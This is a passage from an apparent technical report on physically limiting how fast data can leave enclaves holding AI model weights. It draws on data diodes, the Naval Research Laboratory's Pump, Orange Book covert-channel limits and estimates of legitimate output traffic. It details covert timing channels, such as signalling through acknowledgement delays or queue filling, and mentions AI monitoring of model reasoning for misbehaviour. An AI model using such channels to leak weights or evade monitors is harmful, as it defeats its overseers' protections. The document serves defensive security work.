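The general form of Shannon's formula, which MIRI also gives, adds up the capacity across all frequencies. With a transmitter equally strong at every frequency, this simple filter with a 10-kilohertz cut-off allows a total of about 45 megabits per second. An ideal filter would limit the same signal to 0.2 megabits per second. A fifth-order Butterworth filter, a steeper design that combines five such stages of attenuation, allows about 0.44 megabits per second. MIRI warns of the same leakage through crude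 filters on power cables.

A fixed clock sets a firmer limit on the link's speed. A flip-flop is a circuit that copies its input each time a clock ticks and holds that value until the next tick. If a fixed oscillator ticks 100,000 times per second, the output can take on at most 100,000 new values per second, each a zero or a one. Shifting a pulse between two ticks or slightly varying its voltage does not change the output.

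The oscillator would also time the sending computer, so that it sends one bit per tick. Traces of the input might still leak through the chip's power supply, so a cautious designer would add a steep filter after the chip. No published proposal for weight enclaves describes this arrangement, but it needs only a few inexpensive parts and no software.

Designs for verifying AI agreements include a similar step, but its purpose is to remove hidden signals, not to slow traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that receives all of a data centre's traffic and sends it out again with new timing, overwriting any header fields where a sender could hide a message. MIRI suggests converting light into an electrical signal at the boundary and then back into light, so that no light from inside reaches the outside. This removes signals hidden in extra colours of light or in polarisation, using transceivers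 that cost a few hundred dollars each. A slow electrical stage between the two optical ones could also slow the traffic down.

### A fast path in and a slow path out

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggested using physically one-way cables for inbound data, but did not know how hard they would be to make. A basic version needs only hobbyist-grade parts. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) describes a gigabit data diode made from two fibre converters and an optical splitter, which together cost about $70 in 2025.

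Each converter has one port that emits light and one that receives it. The builders ran a fibre from the sender's emitting port to the splitter, which sends half the light to the receiving converter. The other half goes back to the sender's own receiving port, because autonegotiation fails if no signal comes back. The builders then covered the receiving converter's unused light source with electrical tape.

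On an enclave's inbound path, the taped-over light source would be inside the enclave and could transmit a gigabit per second. Anyone who removed the tape and attached a fibre could send data out at that speed. A developer should therefore remove the light source or buy a receiver made without one.

Splitters also need care, because light can pass through them in both directions. Defendable Technologies' *Auralis Wave Optical Diode Security Target* (2025) describes a commercial data diode that pairs a splitter with an optical isolator. The device needs no power or configuration, and the company fills it with epoxy so that nobody can rearrange the fibres without destroying the device. It is specified for one infrared wavelength, 1,310 nanometres. Isolators generally work well only near their design wavelength, so light of a different wavelength might get back through.

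RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also relies on data diodes in its design for facilities that protect trained models from the most capable states. It concludes that developers could build such facilities today with proven technologies.

The largest inbound transfer may be the model itself. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, loading a model onto the machines exceeded the one-megabyte threshold that ordinary requests stayed below. In an enclave, the model would arrive over the fast path.

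A slow outbound path can also slow inbound traffic, because most network software uses TCP, a protocol in which the receiver keeps confirming what has arrived. A receiver typically sends one acknowledgement of about 40 bytes for every two packets. At a gigabit per second, about 81,000 full-size packets arrive every second, and the acknowledgements alone would need 13 megabits per second going out, more than a 10-megabit link can carry. On the 115,200-baud serial link, acknowledgements would hold inbound traffic below one megabyte per second even if the link carried nothing else.

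Industrial data diodes avoid this with proxies, programs that stand in for the distant computer. A proxy on the sending side returns the acknowledgements the sender requires and forwards only the data. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes this method for equipment that controls power grids. Other software can add forward error correction, extra data that lets the receiver reconstruct lost pieces without having them sent again.

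An enclave could combine forward error correction with brief reports over the slow path. Suppose a terabyte of training data arrives in a million blocks. The enclave could use one bit per block to report which blocks were damaged, or 125 kilobytes in total. Sending the report over the serial link would take 11 seconds. An intruder could hide stolen data in the report, but the report would still count toward the cap.

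Errors on the outbound path are easier to handle. The enclave adds a short checksum to each message. If the checksum does not match, the outside computer requests another copy over the fast inbound path, so only the repeated message uses outbound capacity. Greenblatt suggested writing a new network protocol for the outbound link, with identifiers of 8 or 16 bits, because TCP's overhead could be larger than the content of very short messages.

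One chip can carry data in both directions. In *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (2026), Cliche, Brock and colleagues built two one-way links in opposite directions on a programmable chip, each with a circuit that rejects badly formed messages. The checking circuit handles 24 megabits per second, but the links also have a mode in which data bypasses it, so its slowness can't replace a physical cap. Separate devices for the two directions would also be easier to inspect than one shared chip.

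### Adding up the links

The capacities of parallel links add together. Ten links of 10 megabits per second can carry as much data as one link of 100. A developer who installs a backup link doubles the cap, unless a mechanical switch allows only one link to be connected at a time. If several enclaves hold the same model, an intruder in all of them could take a different part from each, so their caps add up too.

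A single cable can contain several links. The standard nine-pin RS-232 port on a PC has three outgoing wires: one data wire and two control wires that tell the other device when the computer is ready. Software can switch the control wires on and off, so each could carry data that bypasses a limiter on the data wire. The outbound cable should contain only the data wire and an electrical ground.

### Measuring the maximum rate

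The simplest test is to take full control of the enclave's last computer, send random data as fast as possible for a day, and measure how much arrives outside. Random data is used because compression along the way could distort the measurement. The testers should then replace the computers at both ends with faster equipment and keep raising the speed, since the limit must not depend on either computer.

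They should not stop when errors appear. Suppose doubling the speed causes one bit in ten, at random, to arrive wrong. With the best possible error correction, a thief could still recover about 0.53 bits of information for every bit sent. Because the link sends twice as many bits, it would carry slightly more information than before.

Sending data in this way gives only a lower limit on the link's capacity, because a cleverer encoding might carry more. To find an upper limit, engineers can feed in test signals of increasing frequency, record how strongly each one comes out, and measure the noise when nothing is being sent. Shannon's formula then gives a rate that no encoding can exceed, provided the engineers base the calculation on the strongest signal that could reach the limiting part. MIRI points out that real devices never quite reach this rate. For a link with a flip-flop, the engineers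 would check with an oscilloscope that the output changes only when the clock ticks.

Individual chips vary, so these measurements must be made on the installed parts and repeated after any replacement. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues already calls for developers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. It does not describe a test of the outbound link's maximum speed, and nobody is publicly known to have run one on a link that protects model weights.

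## What high-assurance systems have done with one-way and slow links

Governments, power companies and privacy-minded programmers have connected sensitive computers to less trusted ones for decades. Most of the devices they use let data travel in only one direction. A few systems also limit how fast data can leak, mainly with software. None of the systems described here was built to protect one very large file, so each supports only part of the case for a slow outbound link.

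### Diodes that point inward

A secret network often needs data from a less secret one, such as news, email or software updates. An ordinary network connection would bring the data in but could also let secrets out. A data diode allows data to flow only inward.

*An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999) describes a data diode built from ordinary fibre-optic transceivers for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. Each transceiver uses one fibre to send and another to receive. Stevens connected the fibre that carries data to the more secret computer and left out the one that would carry data back. A third transceiver supplied light to the sender's receiving port, as the splitter does in the $70 diode described earlier.

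The security comes entirely from the missing return fibre. Stevens argued that anyone could confirm it was missing by looking at the cables, and expected the device to satisfy very high levels of formal assurance. Transceivers that send and receive through a single fibre are useless for this purpose.

The sending computer gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so Stevens's software numbers every file and email, and a program on the secret network lists any missing numbers. A person then has to pass the list back so that the sender can resend those items. That person is in effect a very slow outbound link, and can read everything before it leaves the secret network.

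Vendors of current products make similar claims about direction. Defendable Technologies says of its Auralis Wave diode that "no data can be passed, either explicitly or covertly, in the reverse direction". The company wrote this for an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. It chose assurance level 2 of 7, with an added requirement for handling reports of flaws. It assumes that the diode is the only connection between the two networks, that the site is physically secure and that authorised users are not hostile. Numbered seals show whether anyone has opened the case.

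None of the security functions the company lists for the diode limits the data rate. The diode's parts are passive, so the equipment at each end largely determines the speed. A developer could use such a device for an enclave's fast inbound path, but the device's evaluation would not show how quickly data could leave by another route.

### Diodes that point outward

A diode can also protect the network that sends the data. Stevens points out that an ordinary connection makes a well-protected network only as secure as the weaker network it joins. If a diode only lets data out of the protected network, nobody on the weaker network, including its administrators, can alter the protected one through that link.

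Nuclear power plants use one-way links so that office staff can get readings from the plant's control and safety systems but nobody in the offices can send those systems commands. Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in 2010, arranges a plant's networks in levels and allows data to flow only outward from the two most protected levels. Operators commonly enforce this rule with data diodes. The NRC's *Secure Network Design* (2012), which Sandia National Laboratories wrote, supplements the guide with more detailed technical criteria for people who design or review plant networks, including criteria for enforcing the permitted flows of data. It covers all of a plant's digital systems.

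A nuclear plant's outbound link, like an enclave's, sends data only outward, but its main purpose is to keep hostile commands out rather than to limit theft. Readings can therefore leave as fast as the equipment allows, and an intruder already inside the control network could send out everything stored there at the diode's full speed. Nuclear plants show that organisations can run important systems with a one-way outbound link, but they offer no experience of making that link slow.

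An election office must similarly publish results online without letting anyone alter the database that holds them. *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes* describes a diode that Jones and Bowersox designed for this purpose at the University of Iowa. They wanted election officials, observers and losing candidates to be able to understand it.

They chose RS-232, the old serial standard, to meet that aim. They rejected USB, FireWire and Ethernet because those connections need signals in both directions even when the data goes only one way. They also rejected optical fibre, because it is hard to tell which way the data travels without taking the device apart. A visible gap between two cables shows that one path is missing, but not what the electronics at each end of the remaining fibre can do, so a fibre diode is harder to check by eye than Stevens had thought.

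The Iowa design physically resembles a slow outbound link for an enclave. Jones and Bowersox chose the serial port for its simplicity rather than its low speed, but that simplicity would also help an AI developer, because an inspector with little training could trace the single data wire and identify each part along it.

### Tinfoil Chat

Tinfoil Chat is a free messaging program that keeps encryption keys off any computer with a two-way connection to the internet. Its developer, posting as maqp (2026), in *Tinfoil Chat (TFC)*, describes a system of three computers for each user:

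1. The user types a message on the Source Computer, which encrypts it and sends it through a diode.
2. The Networked Computer passes the encrypted message to the recipient over the internet. It also receives encrypted messages from other people.
3. Incoming messages pass through a second diode to the Destination Computer, which decrypts and displays them.

An attacker who takes over the Networked Computer gets only encrypted messages and public keys. A malicious message might infect the Destination Computer, but that computer has no outgoing link. The Source Computer can send data out, but once the user has set it up, no data can reach it over a network.

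Each diode is an optocoupler in a serial connection. Like the extra chip in Grokya, it blocks the return path even if an attacker reprograms the serial adapters, according to the project's build instructions, *TTL Data Diode (perfboard)*.

These links are fairly slow, but their slowness does not protect the keys. According to TFC's *FAQ*, a well-built unit should sustain about 1 megabit per second, and users choose the speed in the settings. The optocoupler is rated at 50 million symbols per second. At 1 megabit per second, a 256-bit key would cross in about a quarter of a millisecond, while a terabyte would take about three months. maqp warns that a Source Computer compromised during installation can send out its keys by itself.

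The project also has a much slower link, the user's own typing. To add a contact, the user has to read a long public key from the Networked Computer's screen and type it into the Source Computer, because copying it automatically would give malware a way in. This takes one or two minutes per contact, which maqp considers tolerable, but encryption designed to resist quantum computers needs much longer keys. maqp says that how to make typing those keys bearable is an open research problem. A developer that set an enclave's cap to suit today's outputs could face a similar difficulty if those outputs grew.

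No outside firm has audited Tinfoil Chat, and maqp says there is no money for an audit. The hardware makes some errors in the code less dangerous, since a fault in the Destination Computer's software cannot add a physical connection for sending data out.

Users who do not want three computers can run the three programs in separate virtual machines on one computer. This version is weaker, partly because the software that passes messages between the virtual machines reports when its queue is full. Malware in the receiving machine could signal to malware in the sending one by letting the queue fill and empty. The US Naval Research Laboratory studied the same kind of leak in the early 1990s.

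### How acknowledgements leak

The laboratory's researchers wanted to send data from a less secret system, which they called Low, to a more secret one called High. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, found both of the usual one-way methods unreliable. If Low writes into High's memory, it receives no confirmation that a message arrived intact. If High reads from Low's memory, Low cannot detect when it is safe to overwrite a message with the next.

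Acknowledgements solve this problem. Suppose a gateway between the two systems buffers messages until High is ready for them, and acknowledges each message from Low as soon as it is in the buffer. All acknowledgements look alike, so High seems unable to send information through them.

Malware running in both systems can nevertheless use their timing:

1. High stops accepting messages, and Low keeps sending them until the buffer is full.
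2. Low sends one more message. The gateway has no room for it and cannot acknowledge it yet.
3. High accepts a message after either one unit of time or two. This frees a place in the buffer, and the gateway stores Low's message and acknowledges it.
4. Low measures the wait. One unit means 0, and two units mean 1.
5. The buffer is full again, so High can send the next bit in the same way.

Kang and Moskowitz calculated how much this channel can carry. Let *N*(*k*) be the number of different sequences of zeros and ones that take exactly *k* units to send. The last bit of any sequence took either one unit or two, so

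*N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − 1) + *N*(*k* − 2)

The number of sequences follows the Fibonacci rule, so each extra unit of time eventually multiplies it by about 1.618. The base-2 logarithm of 1.618 is 0.69, so the channel carries 0.69 bits per unit of time. If High also uses waits of three units, four units and so on, the capacity rises towards one bit per unit but never exceeds it.

If the shortest possible wait is one millisecond, the acknowledgements can leak up to 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second, and leaking a terabyte would take more than 250 years. On a faster network with waits of 10 microseconds, the terabyte would take about two and a half years.

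### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz considered the simplest remedy, which would be to limit the rate of acknowledgements to meet US government guidelines. This would slow all the inbound traffic, because Low has to wait for each acknowledgement before it sends the next message.

Their alternative, the Pump, is a gateway that controls the timing of acknowledgements. It keeps a moving average of how long High took to accept recent messages. It then delays each acknowledgement to Low by a random amount, chosen so that Low's average wait roughly matches that average.

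Matching the averages keeps the buffer from filling. If the Pump acknowledged messages faster than High accepted them, Low would send too many and the buffer would fill, which the malware needs. If the Pump acknowledged them more slowly, High would sit idle. When no malware is present, Low can still send messages about as fast as High can process them, so the protection barely slows traffic.

The random delays hide what remains of High's timing. Kang and Moskowitz draw them from an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common but arbitrarily long ones are possible. A distribution with a fixed maximum would be unsafe, because High could signal to Low with a delay longer than the maximum, which could not have come from the random draw. In practice the Pump needs a time limit, but engineers can set it far above the average delay.

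Malware can still try to send a bit by filling the buffer, but the moving average makes this slow. Suppose the average covers the last 100 messages. High has to accept 100 messages quickly to bring the average down, then pause until Low has filled the buffer, before it can send its signal. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that this takes at least 201 units of time. The pause also raises the average, so the Pump delays later acknowledgements.

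Their worst-case limit on leakage through the Pump is 1/*n* of the limit for the ordinary gateway, where *n* is the number of messages the buffer can hold. With a buffer of 100 messages, a leak of 1,000 bits per second falls to 10. The Pump could reduce the leak further by doubling the average delay when the buffer is 80 percent full and tripling it at 90 percent.

The limit rests partly on judgement, because High could also signal without using the buffer, by slowly raising and lowering the average itself. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse this attack and wrote only that they felt the limit still held. The 1993 paper reports no experiments, though Stevens mentions a later prototype from the same laboratory.

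The Pump is the closest of these precedents to an enclave's outbound link, because its designers accepted a small outward flow and tried to quantify the worst case. Their figure holds only if the Pump works correctly and sends nothing except acknowledgements. An intruder who took it over could send whatever the return connection would carry. Stevens expected a pump to be much harder to evaluate than a diode, which is equivalent to a pump with a zero-capacity return path.

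A physically slow return path would limit the damage from a compromised pump, but it would also bring back the problem that Kang and Moskowitz wanted to avoid, unless the inbound traffic needed very few acknowledgements. An enclave can arrange that with the error-correcting codes and brief damage reports described earlier. A pump can hide the timing of acknowledgements because they have no other content, but an enclave's main outbound traffic consists of answers, which have to carry varying information that an intruder may be able to alter.

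### One bit per second

The guidelines Kang and Moskowitz had in mind came from the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, often called the Orange Book. The department first published the criteria in 1983 and, with a few changes, adopted them as a standard in 1985. They applied to computers that ran programs at several levels of secrecy at once.

Programs that share a computer can signal to each other in many ways. One way uses the numbers that some operating systems give programs in the order they start. A program that handles secret data can send a 1 by starting another program, or a 0 by doing nothing. A program with a lower security level starts two programs of its own, one before the signal and one after, and checks whether their numbers are consecutive. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) puts the capacity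 of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems.

The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* describes channels of less than 1 bit per second as "acceptable in most application environments". It calls a rate above 100 bits per second "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Wherever possible, a system should also be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. The chapter permits small leaks because closing every channel would be costly and would slow the computer for its legitimate users.

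Gligor's guide, which the US National Computer Security Center published, concedes that no specific policy justifies these figures. It argues that the right limit depends on what the system protects, and the arithmetic supports this:

| Secret | Size | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 100 bits per second | Time at 10,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 64 bits | 64 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 6 milliseconds |
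| Text of 750 words | 4.5 kilobytes | 10 hours | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| One satellite image | 262 kilobytes | 24 days | 6 hours | 3.5 minutes |
| 10,000 satellite images | 2.6 GB | 660 years | 6.6 years | 24 days |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 25 years |

Going from 1 to 100 bits per second cuts the time needed to steal a short document from ten hours to six minutes. The difference hardly matters for a terabyte of weights, which would take far too long to steal at either rate.

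The keys and satellite images are Gligor's examples. In the key example, a system creates 64-bit keys for login sessions of eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so even a rate well below the usual limit is too high. Gligor suggests 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would expire before a thief had all of it.

That figure is roughly the size of the secret divided by the time for which it matters. For a 1 TB model that has to stay secret for two years, the same division gives about 127,000 bits per second, more than 50 million times the limit for the key. The actual limit would need to be lower, because a thief can shrink the weights before sending them.

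The second example is a system that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images. Through a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a thief could take about 18 images per hour, which is less than 0.2 percent of the collection. Gligor calls this threat negligible and would accept that rate "or even higher", although 10,000 bits per second is a hundred times the rate the Orange Book called high. By coincidence, RAND's tentative cap for a 1 TB model at Security Level 4 is similar, at about 13 kilobits per second.

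Gligor's argument about the images resembles the one for slow links around AI models, but it relies on someone noticing the theft. The channel would have to operate for a long time, and Gligor thought a later check of the system's records would very probably reveal it. An undetected thief could take the whole collection in 24 days. The draft SL5 standard calls for a cap that works even if nobody notices the theft, and the same 10,000 bits per second would come much closer to being such a cap for a terabyte of weights.

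Another reason slow links protect weights better than images is that most fragments of a model are of little use without the rest, except in the designs that RAND warned about. Each stolen photograph is useful alone, so a thief benefits within the first few minutes.

### Limits set in software

Gligor describes several ways to slow a covert channel, mostly by changing the operating system. The system can give programs random ID numbers. It can make the clock that programs use to time each other less precise, which slowed one VAX computer by 5 to 6 percent. It can run extra programs that interfere with the signals, which reduces the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75 percent. It can also add delays to the operations that a channel uses.

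Gligor advises developers to make such delays adjustable. Administrators can then see how much each delay slows the system, and can change the values when the same software runs on a faster machine. As with other software rate limits, an intruder with an administrator's account could remove the delays. The guide leaves out channels that only administrators can exploit, because administrators have to be trusted anyway and usually have easier ways to disclose secrets. Designers of a weight enclave cannot assume that administrators are trustworthy.

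A limit on the average rate can also be misleading for a short secret. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity alone does not measure the danger of a covert channel. Capacity describes what a channel can carry over a long period, so a channel that is silent nearly all the time could have a very low capacity and still leak a key in a single burst. A terabyte of weights is too large to leak in one burst, so long-term capacity is the appropriate measure for weights.

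An enclave also holds short secrets. At 10,000 bits per second, an attacker could send out a 256-bit encryption key in 26 milliseconds and a 250-kilobyte description of a model's architecture in a little over three minutes. A rate cap low enough to protect either would also stop the enclave from sending useful answers.

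## The outbound traffic an enclave still needs

How slow an outbound link can be depends on how much legitimate data has to cross it. No AI developer has published a breakdown of what leaves the machines that hold its weights, so outsiders have to estimate this traffic from how much text AI chips produce and how people use that text.

### What has to leave

According to nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world consists of answers to users, diagnostics and administrators' remote sessions. A weight enclave would have similar traffic. Its users would be researchers and AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. The enclave would also send out experimental results and, occasionally, weights or training updates.

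These items differ enormously in size. The table compares them on two of the links described earlier, the 115,200-baud serial link and the 10-megabit optical link.

| What leaves | Size | Time on the serial link | Time on the 10-megabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alert | 1 kilobyte | 0.09 seconds | 0.8 milliseconds |
| One screen of text in an administrator's session | 1.9 kilobytes | 0.2 seconds | 1.5 milliseconds |
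| Answer of 750 words | 4.5 kilobytes | 0.4 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | 1.4 MB | 2 minutes | 1 second |
| One day of raw logs from 10,000 machines | 173 GB | 6 months | 38 hours |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 2.8 years | 9 days |
| One training update for a model with 671 billion weights | 1.3 TB | 3.7 years | 12 days |

The sizes of the alert and the logs are illustrative. The logs assume that each machine writes one 200-byte line per second.

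Alerts and administrators' sessions need very little capacity. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, likewise expects the total traffic from remote sessions to be tiny. Raw logs are a bigger problem because 10,000 machines would write them faster than the 10-megabit link could send them. A developer would have to store and analyse the logs inside the enclave and send out only alerts and summaries. Investigators who needed the full logs would have to go to the enclave or have a copy carried out on a drive.

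### A research enclave on a serial link

Text can leave an enclave as token numbers, which take up less space than letters. Each token in a language model's output comes from a fixed list, and 17 bits are enough to number a list of 131,072 tokens. A computer outside with the same list can turn the numbers back into text. An answer of 750 words is about 1,000 tokens, so it shrinks from 4.5 to about 2.1 kilobytes, even before compression.

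After start and stop bits, the 115,200-baud link carries 92,160 bits of data per second, or about 5,400 tokens. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second without a break and every token has to leave the enclave, the link can serve 108 agents. Real agents pause while their commands run, and much of what they write is reasoning that nobody outside needs. If only one token in ten has to leave, the link can serve more than 1,000 agents. A thief would still need over two years to send a terabyte through it. RAND's tentative cap of 5 percent per year, applied to a 1 TB model, would allow about 750 tokens per second, which is enough for 15 agents if every token leaves, or 150 if one in ten does.

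Some people already use far more than this. TechNews' *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2026 that the company's heaviest internal user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month. That averages 39,000 tokens per second, seven times what the serial link can carry. Most of these tokens are probably input, because agents repeatedly reread files and their own earlier steps, and input would reach an enclave over the fast inbound path. But if a tenth were output, and all of it had to leave the enclave, this one person would use about 70 percent of the link's capacity.

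More typical users need much less. An informal estimate on an online forum in 2026 was that the agents and other model use of about 20 people who work on AI safety produced 5 GB per week in total, which would also fill about 70 percent of the serial link. The 10-megabit link could carry the output of about 3,000 such people, or of about 150 people who each produced as much as OpenAI's heaviest user. A laboratory with several hundred researchers would therefore probably need a link of a few megabits per second, unless it reduced the amount of data that had to leave.

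### Serving the public

A data centre that serves a model to the public sends out much more data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that current hardware running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, generates on the order of 10,000 tokens per second per chip, or fewer. At that rate, with two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips would send about 1.4 MB per second, slightly more than the 10-megabit link can carry. In 11 days, the group would generate as much data as the model's weights take up at two bytes each.

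DeepSeek's own figures for an older generation of chips are lower. The company reported an average of about 14,800 output tokens per second from an eight-chip server. From this, nacicankaya calculates that a standard block of 256 chips would generate 385,000 tokens per second, or about 0.8 MB per second at two bytes per token. The block has 32 servers, of which 26 generate answers and six process prompts.

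Actual traffic today would be far greater because of how developers package answers. When OpenAI's programming interface sends an answer as the model writes it, it wraps each token in a message that also contains the model's name, the time and several identifiers. A message carrying a single word takes up roughly 250 bytes. This packaging would raise the block's output to 96 MB per second, and a data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. An enclave could cut this traffic by a factor of 125 by sending only the token numbers and letting a computer outside add the packaging, but the 200,000 chips would still send about 52 TB per day.

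Estimates that start from developers' total traffic are lower. One forum estimate from early 2026 put the output of a large developer's data centre at 1 to 10 TB per day, and the size of a frontier model also at 1 to 10 TB. It started from the quadrillion tokens that Google processed per month in mid-2025. If a tenth of these were output tokens of two bytes each, and Google spread the work over ten data centres, each centre would send out 700 GB per day. The upper end comes from assuming that traffic grew sixteenfold over the next eight months.

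Google's later figures suggest slower growth. Google (2025) reported that customers were using its models through its programming interface at 7 billion tokens per minute. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports a rate of nearly 32 billion a year later, up 40 percent in three months. If Google's total traffic grew at the same pace, 4.6-fold per year, the 700 GB became about 2 TB by March 2026 and nearly 5 TB by October. Both figures fall within the forum's range, but the one-tenth share and the ten data centres are still guesses.

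If these estimates are even roughly right, a data centre that serves a frontier model to the public may send out as much data every few days, or even every day, as the model's weights contain. A link that can carry that traffic could carry the weights out in the same time, if a thief could use its full capacity. Dividing the service among many small enclaves would not help against an intruder who got into all of them. The draft SL5 standard avoids the problem because its enclaves are designed mainly for internal research.

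### Images and video

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the network traffic from generating images and video on their two test machines. When they requested a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image every two seconds, traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. That is consistent with about 1.4 megabytes per image, as much data as 660,000 tokens at 17 bits each.

Video produced less traffic than images in these tests. Each five-second clip took so much computation that the machines sent data only in widely spaced bursts. The result depends on the hardware, since faster chips would finish clips more often and a large data centre would generate many at once.

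A research enclave could avoid sending most pictures. If a researcher wants a chart, the enclave can send the data and a computer outside can draw it. A thousand data points of four bytes each take up 4 kilobytes. If an agent needs an illustration, it can send a written description to an image generator outside, provided the generator is not itself a protected model. Images that a model only takes as input arrive over the fast inbound path. A public service that sells images or video made by a protected model has to send the files themselves, so it would need a much faster outbound link.

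### Lifetime output compared with model size

A developer could tolerate a very low cap if its best model wrote little more data in its lifetime than its weights contain. Greenblatt argued in 2024 that this might be the case, based on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are findings about how to get the most capable model from a fixed amount of computing power. They recommend training on about 20 tokens per weight.

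Greenblatt expected a model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly far fewer, because very heavy use would justify training a better model. Most of the tokens in use are prompts, which do not have to leave the enclave. Suppose a model is trained on 20 tokens per weight and processes the same number in use, a tenth of them output. It would then write two tokens per weight over its lifetime. At two bytes per token and two bytes per weight, that output would be twice the size of the model.

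Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 that wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all. Greenblatt assumed that GPT-4 took up 1 TB when compressed and that each generation would be ten times larger than the last, which made GPT-6 a 100 TB model. At two bytes per token, the books would take up 1,600 TB, or 16 times as much as the weights. Greenblatt then assumed that very effective compression could store each token in an average of 0.1 bits, which would reduce the books to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

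Developments since then have mostly weakened the argument. Models appear to be smaller than Greenblatt assumed. Anthropic described its weights in 2026 as "multi-terabyte", and forum estimates for frontier models go no higher than about 10 TB. Output has also grown. If a tenth of the tokens that pass through Google's API are output, customers receive 800 trillion output tokens in about six months, as many as in the imagined books. Those tokens come from all of Google's models, but if a single 5 TB model produced a tenth of them, its output at two bytes per token would be 160 TB, or 32 times the size of its weights.

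DeepSeek's figures similarly imply that a block of 256 chips, at 385,000 tokens per second, would write one token for every weight of the 671-billion-weight model in 20 days. A popular model runs on many such blocks, so its output could exceed one token per weight within days. This is still compatible with Greenblatt's broader estimate of at most a few orders of magnitude more output than weights. The more hopeful possibility, that the two are about equal, looks unlikely for any model that a large developer sells to the public.

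For internal research, the amount of outbound traffic depends on what kind of text the models write. Reasoning models, which became common after Greenblatt wrote, generate more tokens because they produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, but most of this reasoning can stay inside the enclave. Agents are harder to accommodate because, in the SL5 design, the experiments that AI systems carry out run in the surrounding network, so an agent's code and commands have to cross the boundary.

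Agent use is also growing fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. For the researchers, that is a doubling every five or six weeks. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds similar growth in the value of the researchers' agent use, measured at OpenAI's public prices. At one doubling per month, a link with ten times the capacity it needed would be full in a little over three months. Replacing the link that often would be expensive, and each upgrade would also make theft faster.

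The number of chips in the enclave limits this growth. Suppose an enclave has 10,000 chips that each generate 1,500 tokens per second, about the average for nacicankaya's block. Together they would generate at most 15 million tokens per second, or 255 megabits per second at 17 bits per token. If one token in 50 has to leave, the enclave needs about 5 megabits per second, however many agents its researchers start. A developer can therefore base a cap on the hardware it intends to install and the share of output that has to leave. Newer chips would raise the limit, and the share is much harder to predict than the hardware.

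### Reducing what has to leave

The draft SL5 standard suggests several ways to reduce that share. Thiergart and colleagues give no measurements of each reduction, but simple examples indicate the scale.

The first is to put data-heavy systems inside the enclave. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, for example, study the numbers a model computes at each layer. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each produces 7,000 two-byte numbers for every token. One token then yields 840 kilobytes of data, about 400,000 times the size of the token itself. Sending that data over the serial link would take over a minute. If the analysis software runs next to the model, only its findings have to leave. But the enclave runs only tested and signed code, so researchers have to wait for approval before trying a new idea.

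Greenblatt suggested a related arrangement with three zones. The inner zone holds the weights, the middle zone holds servers for approved researchers on the same site, and the outer zone communicates with the rest of the world. The developer limits outbound data from both the inner and the middle zone. Researchers who use the model heavily can keep their data in the middle zone, since many kinds of research never require sending it further. The SL5 Network plays much the same role as this middle zone, but the standard's physical cap applies where data leaves the inner zone.

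A developer can also remove reasoning tokens before an answer leaves the enclave. If a model reasons for 20,000 tokens and then writes an answer of 1,000, this cuts the traffic by a factor of 21. When a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and software picks the best, the other 15 can stay inside. However, researchers may want to study the reasoning, and security staff may want to check it for signs of misbehaviour. Greenblatt proposed storing all of it in the data centre, having another AI system monitor it, and sending out only the parts the monitor flags.

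Summarizing results reduces traffic even further. Suppose researchers test a model on 10,000 questions and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. The full answers total 21 MB and take half an hour to cross the serial link. A list of which answers were right needs one bit per question, or 1,250 bytes, and crosses in a tenth of a second. Researchers who want to know why the model failed can then request a few of the wrong answers.

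The most ambitious suggestion is to send out only the plan of an experiment and let a weaker model outside carry it out. A plan of 500 tokens might lead the weaker model to write 50,000 tokens of code and commands, which would cut outbound traffic by a factor of 100. The weaker model can send its results and requests for further instructions back over the fast inbound path. This works only if the weaker model is capable enough. If the strong model's main advantage is that it makes fewer mistakes in long code, a plan conveys little of that advantage.

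Multiplying these savings together would overstate the total, because a plan sent without its reasoning already leaves out much of what the other measures would remove. The measures are meant to let the developer install a slower link without disrupting research. They do not restrain an intruder, who can ignore them and send whatever fits through the link.

### Transfers too big for the link

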